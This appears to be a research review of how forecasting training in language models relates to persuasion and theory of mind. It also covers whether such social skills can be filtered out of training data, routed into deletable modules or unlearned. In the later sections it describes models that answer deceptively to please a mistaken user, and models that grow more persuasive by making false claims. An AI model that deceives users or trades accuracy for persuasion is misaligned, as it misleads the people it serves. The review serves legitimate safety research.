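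In their experiments, the division made Brier scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. So even within forecasting, training can harm one skill and barely affect another, and a before-and-after test that counted only correct top choices would not detect the harm.

### Training on world events

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. The models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day on a fixed set of 500 questions. They had practised only on yes-or-no questions but also improved at multiple-choice and numerical ones, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. However, the models could look up prediction markets during their searches, so they may have partly learned to find a market price and repeat it.

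*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that option by replaying past events with an archive of dated news. At each step, the model sees only articles published by that step's date and never sees the market price. The paper's Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what they would be under the usual rule.

In one study, training a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's research and forecasts lowered its Brier score on 230 later events from 0.924 to 0.749. This is a big improvement, but the model started out worse than splitting the probability equally among the outcomes, which would score 0.771. The best of the 12 models in the study's main comparison scored 0.546, and the market scored 0.498. A large gain from training therefore doesn't always put a model ahead of what its general capability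 predicts.

The *AlphaBet* experiment used the same events but rewarded outcomes instead of imitation. Training improved the score of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort (0.624). The researchers then gave several models the articles found by the trained and untrained versions and asked for forecasts. Each model did better with the trained version's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. That ability might also help a model work out what a negotiator wants, so these results don't rule out that training improved social skill too.

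The earlier paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a small, 14-billion-parameter model with rewards based on outcomes improved its ordinary Brier score on Polymarket questions from 0.214 to 0.197, the level of OpenAI's o1. The paper also argues for training on a much larger scale.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, did the most to check whether forecasting training affects anything else. They used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. OpenForecaster, their 8-billion-parameter model, must name an answer and give its probability. When they rewarded only the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut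 this to about 4%. On 302 later questions, the final model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size.

After this training on forecasts, the model's confidence also matched its accuracy better on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro. Its score on a theory-of-mind test that graded probabilities might also rise because of this better calibration, even if the model understood people no better than before.

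Some gains did not carry over even within forecasting. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final mix. When the *AlphaBet* researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, the model searched less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Its Brier score improved on one benchmark but worsened on the other, from 0.731 to 0.765. The researchers suspect that the model had not learned to look for evidence because the articles were already supplied during training.

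### Training on numerical series

Forecasting a numerical series, such as hourly wind power, is a different task from forecasting an event described in words. In *CastFlow*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on electricity prices, transformer temperatures, wind and solar power, and river flow. In every comparison they plotted, the trained model had lower errors than Grok 4, a much larger general-purpose model without this training.

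The small model relied heavily on other systems. Grok 4 chose which analyses to run and checked the forecasts, and the small model started from a weighted average of forecasts by specialised programs. Without this starting point, the system's mean squared error on wind power rose from 1,720 to 2,718. The whole system had lower errors than all 21 other methods on nine of ten datasets.

River flow doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. This experiment therefore supports the idea that a developer can build a strong numerical forecaster without training social skill, but it provides little evidence about a model that forecasts resignations.

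Stock prices fall somewhere in between, because the forecast is a number but depends partly on news and on other traders. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, gave models tools for looking up prices, indicators and news about companies in the S&P 500. They first trained the models on examples of good research, then rewarded their forecasts. A forecast in the wrong direction scores 0. One in the right direction scores

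$$100 \times \frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}$$

where $p$ is the predicted return and $y$ is the actual one. If a stock rises 5%, a forecast of 3% scores 75 and a forecast of 0.5% scores 18.

Special training raised a small, 30-billion-parameter model's average score from 27.4 to 54.7, higher than every frontier model in the comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 52.4, Claude Fable 5 scored 48.0 and GPT-5.6 scored 45.5. A simple rule based on momentum scored 42.0.

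Part of this lead may come from practice with the scoring rule. The frontier models typically predicted moves less than half as large as the real ones. This caution is reasonable for something as unpredictable as a stock, but it loses points under the rule, and only the trained models had learned from that rule. GLM-5.3 got the direction right more often than the trained model (81.6% vs. 78.3%), and it would have matched the trained model's score if it had averaged 67 instead of 64.2 on those correct calls. But practice with the rule can't explain the whole lead. Multiplying an untrained 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts by the best constants raised its score from 24.0 to only 34.2, while training raised it to 47.0.

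The researchers had also selected test cases in which the available evidence pointed towards what later happened. On all 412 candidate cases from March to June 2026, the trained 30-billion-parameter model scored 35.2, still ahead of the momentum rule at 28.3 and GPT-5.6 at 26.6. The smaller trained model scored 25.9, below both. The larger model's lead is therefore not just a result of how the cases were selected, at least on this measure.

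### What a lead in forecasting leaves open

None of the main results in these studies includes a test of theory of mind, strategic play or persuasion:

| Study | What improved | Other abilities measured |
|---|---|---|
| *FutureWorld* | Yes-or-no forecasts | Other formats of forecasting question |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | Forecasts of events | None |
| *AlphaBet* | Forecasts of events | Finding evidence, as part of forecasting |
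| Chandak and colleagues | Open-ended forecasts | Calibration on facts, science and general knowledge |
| Guo and colleagues | Stock forecasts | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Numerical series | None |

Specialized training can raise a model's forecasting skill above the level that its general capability predicts, as the stock study shows. But a lead in forecasting does not show that social skill stayed the same. Suppose a small model scores 40 on forecasting and 30 on persuasion, while a frontier model scores 70 on both. Training raises the small model to 80 on forecasting and 50 on persuasion. Its persuasion score rose half as much as its forecasting score, but training looks as if it separated the two skills because the small model now beats the frontier model at forecasting and still trails it at persuasion.

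### Training for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of persuasion training, also measured factual accuracy. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Across the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59 percentage point increase in persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

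They then tried two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. First, they fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The Llama model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one that GPT-4o predicted would be most persuasive.

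Selecting replies in this way raised persuasion by 2.32 points, about as much as the trend predicts from 29 times more compute. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model that had used about 50 times the compute. Persuasion, like forecasting, can therefore be much better than a model's size predicts.

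At the same time, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points when the system selected replies, but rose by 4.89 points when the models imitated persuasive conversations. The false claims seem to be a side effect. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and making more claims was associated with greater persuasion. Telling a model to invent information increased the number of false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

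OpenAI's own training made a bigger difference. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. Its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Testing both versions on forecasting questions would be easy, but OpenAI may have changed many things between them.

A model that argues less accurately doesn't necessarily forecast worse, because it could use false claims to win an argument and still give accurate probabilities when asked for them. In the reply-selection experiment, the weights of the model that wrote the replies did not change, so neither did its forecasting ability. This shows that a developer can make a system more persuasive without improving the underlying model's forecasts. A company selling a safe forecaster would need to improve forecasts without adding persuasion,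 and the experiment doesn't show that this is possible.

The experiment also makes the worry about conditional forecasts more concrete, because combining a model that predicts people's reactions with a program that picks the best reply was enough to raise persuasion. But this predictor had learned from tens of thousands of persuasive conversations. A model trained on elections and prices might be much worse at predicting how one person will react to one sentence.

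Training for persuasion may not teach a model much about people either. Giving the models information about the listener, such as their existing opinion and their reasons for it, raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised it by 2.29 points compared with just telling them to be persuasive.

### Training theory of mind and strategic play

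Training can also raise theory-of-mind scores sharply. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, significantly improved every Qwen model in the study. A 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on some tests and did especially well on fourth-order questions, which ask what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes.

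Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer raised their scores on many tests about as much as larger models did, but they stopped writing out clear, structured reasoning. They may have learned shortcuts specific to those tests. The larger models developed some reasoning that transferred to other problems.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven mixtures of theory-of-mind data and tested it on 12 tasks, some of them kept out of training. It reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that the model had not learned a theory of mind that generalises. If training on one test of beliefs doesn't help with another, it is unlikely to help much with forecasting. The hide-and-seek experiment by Xie and colleagues is consistent with this, since a model learned to play better while reporting its opponent's beliefs very poorly.

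Training on games seems to transfer more widely to other skills. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models trained by playing tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. This raised their scores on reasoning tests by up to 10.5%, although the training included no problems from the subjects tested. In one comparison, the average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6. Training models to imitate 25,000 games by expert players also improved several scores, but less than self-play did.

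If playing against opponents improves general reasoning, and better reasoning improves forecasts, then training a model to negotiate could make it a somewhat better forecaster, even without a direct link between the two skills. Forecasting training might also improve social skill. Chandak and colleagues found better calibration after forecasting training on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are among the eight reasoning tests in *SPIRAL*.

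Researchers still disagree about how much training on games improves other skills. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play mostly teaches tricks for one game, because the model learns only from who won. It proposes giving more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks useful elsewhere. The researchers tested this method on mathematics, general reasoning and programming, but not forecasting. The reasoning tests in *SPIRAL* don't include forecasting either, so it is still a guess that better reasoning would lead to better forecasts.

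### A before-and-after test

The first stage could take little work. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning against their starting models, on subjects both inside and outside their training. Researchers could do the same with OpenForecaster and its starting model, Qwen3-8B. Anyone can download both, so researchers would only need to run the social tests.

A controlled experiment would come next. Researchers would make several copies of one model and give each the same amount of a different kind of training:

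- forecasting questions about people's decisions, such as resignations and negotiations
- forecasting questions about impersonal quantities, such as temperatures and river levels
- mathematics problems, to find out how much any extra training changes social scores
- persuasion or strategic games, to test for effects on forecasting

If social skill rose only in the copy trained to forecast people's decisions, a developer could limit the rise by training on other questions. If it rose just as much in the mathematics copy, learning to forecast would not be the cause. The researchers should use at least two starting models and repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs of the same training can produce different models.

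Every copy would take the same forecasting, general-capability and social tests before and after training. These tests would need the same precautions about market prices, settings and refusals as the missing correlation study. The theory-of-mind tests should also look unlike anything in the training and not score probabilities.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a rise in persuasion counts as matching the rise in forecasting. One option is to compare both with the effect of compute. On ForecastBench's 2024 trend, ten times more compute lowers the Brier score by about 0.03, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study it adds 1.59 points of persuasion. A transfer ratio could then be

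$$T = \frac{\Delta P / 1.59}{\Delta B / 0.03}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the rise in persuasion in points and $\Delta B$ is the fall in the Brier score, both measured against the mathematics copy. If $T$ is 1, forecasting training has raised persuasion as much as a bigger model with the same forecasting gain would. If $T$ is 0, it has raised forecasting alone. Both trends are rough, so the ratio could separate 1 from 0 but not 0.5 from 0.7.

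Suppose training lowers the Brier score by 0.017, as it did for the 14-billion-parameter model. With a ratio of 1, persuasion would then rise by about 0.9 points. If people's opinions after a conversation, adjusted for their earlier opinions, have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 7,700 people per copy. This is expensive but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited ten times as many people in total. If the forecasting gain were twice as large, a quarter as many people would be enough.

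To show that persuasion stayed the same, a study would need a confidence interval that excludes a rise of 0.9 points. Failing to find a significant rise would not be enough, because a small study could easily miss one of that size. Even if persuasion did stay the same, the company's model would still have all the social skill it had before the forecasting training.

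## Can social skill be kept out of a model or removed from it?

A company could limit the social skill a model has before any forecasting training by leaving the relevant text out of the training data, training the model so that the skill ends up in parts the company can delete, or trying to remove the skill afterwards. No published experiment appears to have used any of these methods to make a model safer by weakening its persuasion or theory of mind. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from attempts to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and other technical subjects.

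### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 specialist documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In the strict version, they removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to identify and keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data.

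The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of hazardous biology that required them to evaluate each possible answer separately. They did not do noticeably worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

Anthropic's filtering had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its scores on other subjects did not drop significantly. The researchers didn't test whether the loss would persist after retraining.

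They also found that a filter can do well in tests and still fail on real training data. Of their six classifiers, the most accurate on test documents was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. Manipulative writing would probably be even harder to define in instructions.

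Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. They labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. They then either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. With blank markers, a model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute only to about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

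### Confining a skill to parts that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text, and any that slips through teaches the whole model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed training one part of the model on the unwanted subject and deleting that part later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia:

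1. In each layer, they reserved a few units for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. When the model read text labelled as biology, training adjusted only the reserved units.
3. When it read text labelled as something else, they switched the reserved units off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
4. When it read text with no clear label, training adjusted everything.
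5. After training, they set the reserved units to zero.

Even unlabelled text about biology mostly changes the reserved units, because those units already specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million.

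In the Wikipedia experiment, deleting the reserved units removed more of the model's biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did. It also removed more than a stricter filter that excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles too, and it preserved more knowledge of those related subjects. The resulting model was slightly weaker overall, as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute. However, the model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text rather than what it could do.

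Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each unwanted subject (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) its own deletable module and tested the method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. After one training run, a company can serve the model with any combination of modules switched on. If social skill had its own module, the company could give a professional mediator a version with it and everyone else a version without it.

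Deleting a module leaves a model with much of its ability to predict text on that module's subject. When half of the training data had no labels, a model with a module deleted still predicted text on the subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Filtering left more of this ability, and the filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Some of the remaining ability is knowledge of ordinary grammar, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

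Roland and colleagues warn that if an unwanted skill overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no method that separates them cleanly. They also don't know whether the separation lasts through the later stages of training, when a developer would teach the model to forecast.

### Unlearning afterwards

A company that starts from someone else's finished model can only try to remove the skill afterwards. One such technique, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activity inside it while harmless text produces the usual activity. Unlearning methods like this are cheap, but further training tends to undo them. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on biology and counted the steps until each one predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model:

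| Method of removal | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 350 |
| Deleting reserved units | 350 |
| Filtering out biology only | 325 |
| Unlearning after training | 50 |

Retraining can undo unlearning even when no one intends it to. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data. A company that used unlearning to remove social skill from a model and then trained it on forecasting questions might therefore bring the skill back by accident.

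Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, which was that circuit-broken models couldn't use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, while filtered models could. A forecasting model is given news articles before almost every forecast, so its prompt may include information the defences were meant to block. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with a passage containing the answer.

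The nearest attempt to remove something social from a model is Tang and Khanna's *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026). They collected questions that a model answers correctly when asked plainly, but falsely when instructed to please a mistaken user. They then trained the model to give its honest answer in both cases. In the simplest version, QwQ-32B answered deceptively on 67% of test questions before the training and about 1% after it.

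That version also made the model worse at keeping secrets, such as a surprise someone was planning. The model kept 2 of 30 secrets, down from 27, and its compliance with harmless instructions fell from 94% to 75%. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge did not fall, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. A company that removed social skill would likewise have to test forecasting directly to detect any damage to it.

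A better version avoided these side effects. It was trained on answers that mentioned the pressure to please the user and then resisted it, and also on following ordinary instructions. It was about as honest as the simplest version and kept 28 secrets. But ten steps of training on deceptive answers brought most of the deception back in both versions. Even before those ten steps, the model had lost a habit rather than a skill, since it could still recognise what the user wanted to hear.

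### From pathogens to people

Success with pathogens is weak evidence that a developer could remove theory of mind. Facts about pathogens appear in specialist documents that a word search can find, while beliefs and intentions appear in almost all writing about people. A model trained on the sentence "The minister cancelled her trip because she feared a leadership challenge" learns something about how fear affects behaviour, but the sentence is also the kind of political news that a forecaster needs. A filter strict enough to exclude it would remove most reporting on politics.

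Masking only the words about her fear would keep the rest of the sentence, but the model could still learn to associate cancelled trips with leadership challenges. Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. In their tests, models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. Theory of mind is a skill rather than a tendency, but like toxic language it doesn't depend on rare facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that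 dangerous knowledge and toxic language call for different unlearning methods, so a method developed for biology might need to be redesigned for social skill.

Persuasion looks easier to filter out, because some of it is in sales manuals, debate transcripts and propaganda. But much of AI's advantage over expert debaters came from supplying more information faster, which a model could do without training on those texts. Persuasion may also be easy to train back in. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that training a small model on harmless persuasive writing made it more likely to try to persuade on most kinds of topic, including harmful ones. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

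*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that models learn in their initial training. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or scheme against people. Those papers would be easy to identify, but removing them would leave a model's everyday understanding of people intact.

### What else breaks when theory of mind breaks

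Some researchers have deliberately damaged theory of mind in trained models, to learn how it works rather than to make the models safer. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affected scores on false-belief stories, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters lowered scores substantially. Llama-3-8B's average fell from 62% to 49%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67% to 43%.

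Overwriting these parameters also made the models worse at copying out a passage, and most lost accuracy on MMLU, so the parameters did not form a separate module for understanding minds. They affect how a model represents the positions of words, so changing them disrupts reading in general. In Jamba, a model that handles word order differently, the researchers found no parameters with this effect. They report the most damaging change they found for each model, which probably makes the effect look larger than a typical change would.

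*On Emergent Social World Models*, by Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, gives the best evidence on what theory of mind shares with other skills. It compares theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 open models, average scores on the two correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two basic language tests did, but that comparison did not control for general reasoning ability, which could raise both scores.

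The researchers then gave 20 of the models pairs of stories that were similar except that only one required thinking about someone's mind. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In its counterpart, a printed bus schedule goes out of date. The researchers found the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, at most 1% of all units, and set them to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed an equal number of the units that differed least.

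Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 and pragmatics scores by 0.30 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. These falls were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from zeroing the comparison units, so most of the harm was not specific to the theory-of-mind units. The extra harm was credible overall, but when the results were split by how the units were chosen, it was credible only for units chosen with stories about false beliefs or economic games.

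Performance on the basic language tests fell by an estimated 0.13, with an interval from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.35. This isn't a credible loss, but a real one is quite possible. The harm to pragmatics also wasn't credibly greater than the harm to basic language. The experiment is evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share some machinery, but it doesn't show that a developer can remove that machinery without harming the rest of the model's language.

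In a further exploratory test on selected models, zeroing the theory-of-mind units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow people and things as a text describes changes to them. It was harmed similarly to theory of mind and pragmatics, while scores on other tests did not fall as consistently. This makes sense, because a model can't work out where Tom will look for his keys without tracking where they were and who moved them.

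A forecaster needs entity tracking even when nobody's intentions matter. Suppose a government holds 79 of 150 seats, then a party with 6 seats leaves and another with 4 joins. The government now has 77 seats, one more than it needs for a majority. A model that missed the second change would count 73 and greatly overestimate the chance that the government loses its next vote. Removing theory of mind in this way might therefore worsen forecasts that don't depend on reading minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test forecasting, so the size of any loss is unknown.

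### Limiting use instead of ability

A company could also leave the social skill in the model and restrict its output. The simplest such system takes a question and returns only a probability. This gives up on Kumar and Garrabrant's aim of an AI that has little information about people, but it avoids damaging the forecasts.

Limiting a system's output to a number removes most of what makes a model persuasive in conversation, because the system can't present many facts, flatter users or respond to their doubts.

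Limiting a model's output to bare numbers doesn't remove its theory of mind or opponent modelling, which it can still use to make forecasts. A number can also influence people. If a forecaster with an excellent record puts the chance of a bank failing at 60%, depositors may withdraw their money without asking for an argument. Users could also compare conditional forecasts for many draft messages and send the one predicted to work best.

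Rounding would make such comparisons harder at little cost to accuracy. Suppose one message gives a 31% chance that a leader resigns and another gives 34%. Rounded to the nearest 10%, both come back as 30%. If the unrounded forecasts are well calibrated and spread evenly between the steps, rounding worsens the average Brier score by only

$$\frac{0.1^2}{12} \approx 0.0008$$

which is about a thirtieth of the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench. The loss matters more for rare disasters, because chances of 1% and 4% would both come back as zero. A determined user could also recover some of the hidden detail by asking many slightly different questions.

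The restriction lasts only as long as the company controls the model. Anyone who stole the weights could use the model's full ability to write and argue, whereas someone who stole a filtered model would have to retrain it to get that ability.

Users also lose the explanations that help them judge a forecast. The company could instead give explanations only to people it has vetted. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts unlearning, which removes a skill in every context, with safety training, which teaches a model to judge whether a request is legitimate. It warns that a model can't judge doubtful cases well without trustworthy information about the real-world context, so the company would have to verify users itself.

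A probability-only system doesn't protect the company's own staff either if they read the model's reasoning to check its work. They would be exposed to whatever persuasive skill the model has, unless they judged the model only by its record on resolved questions.
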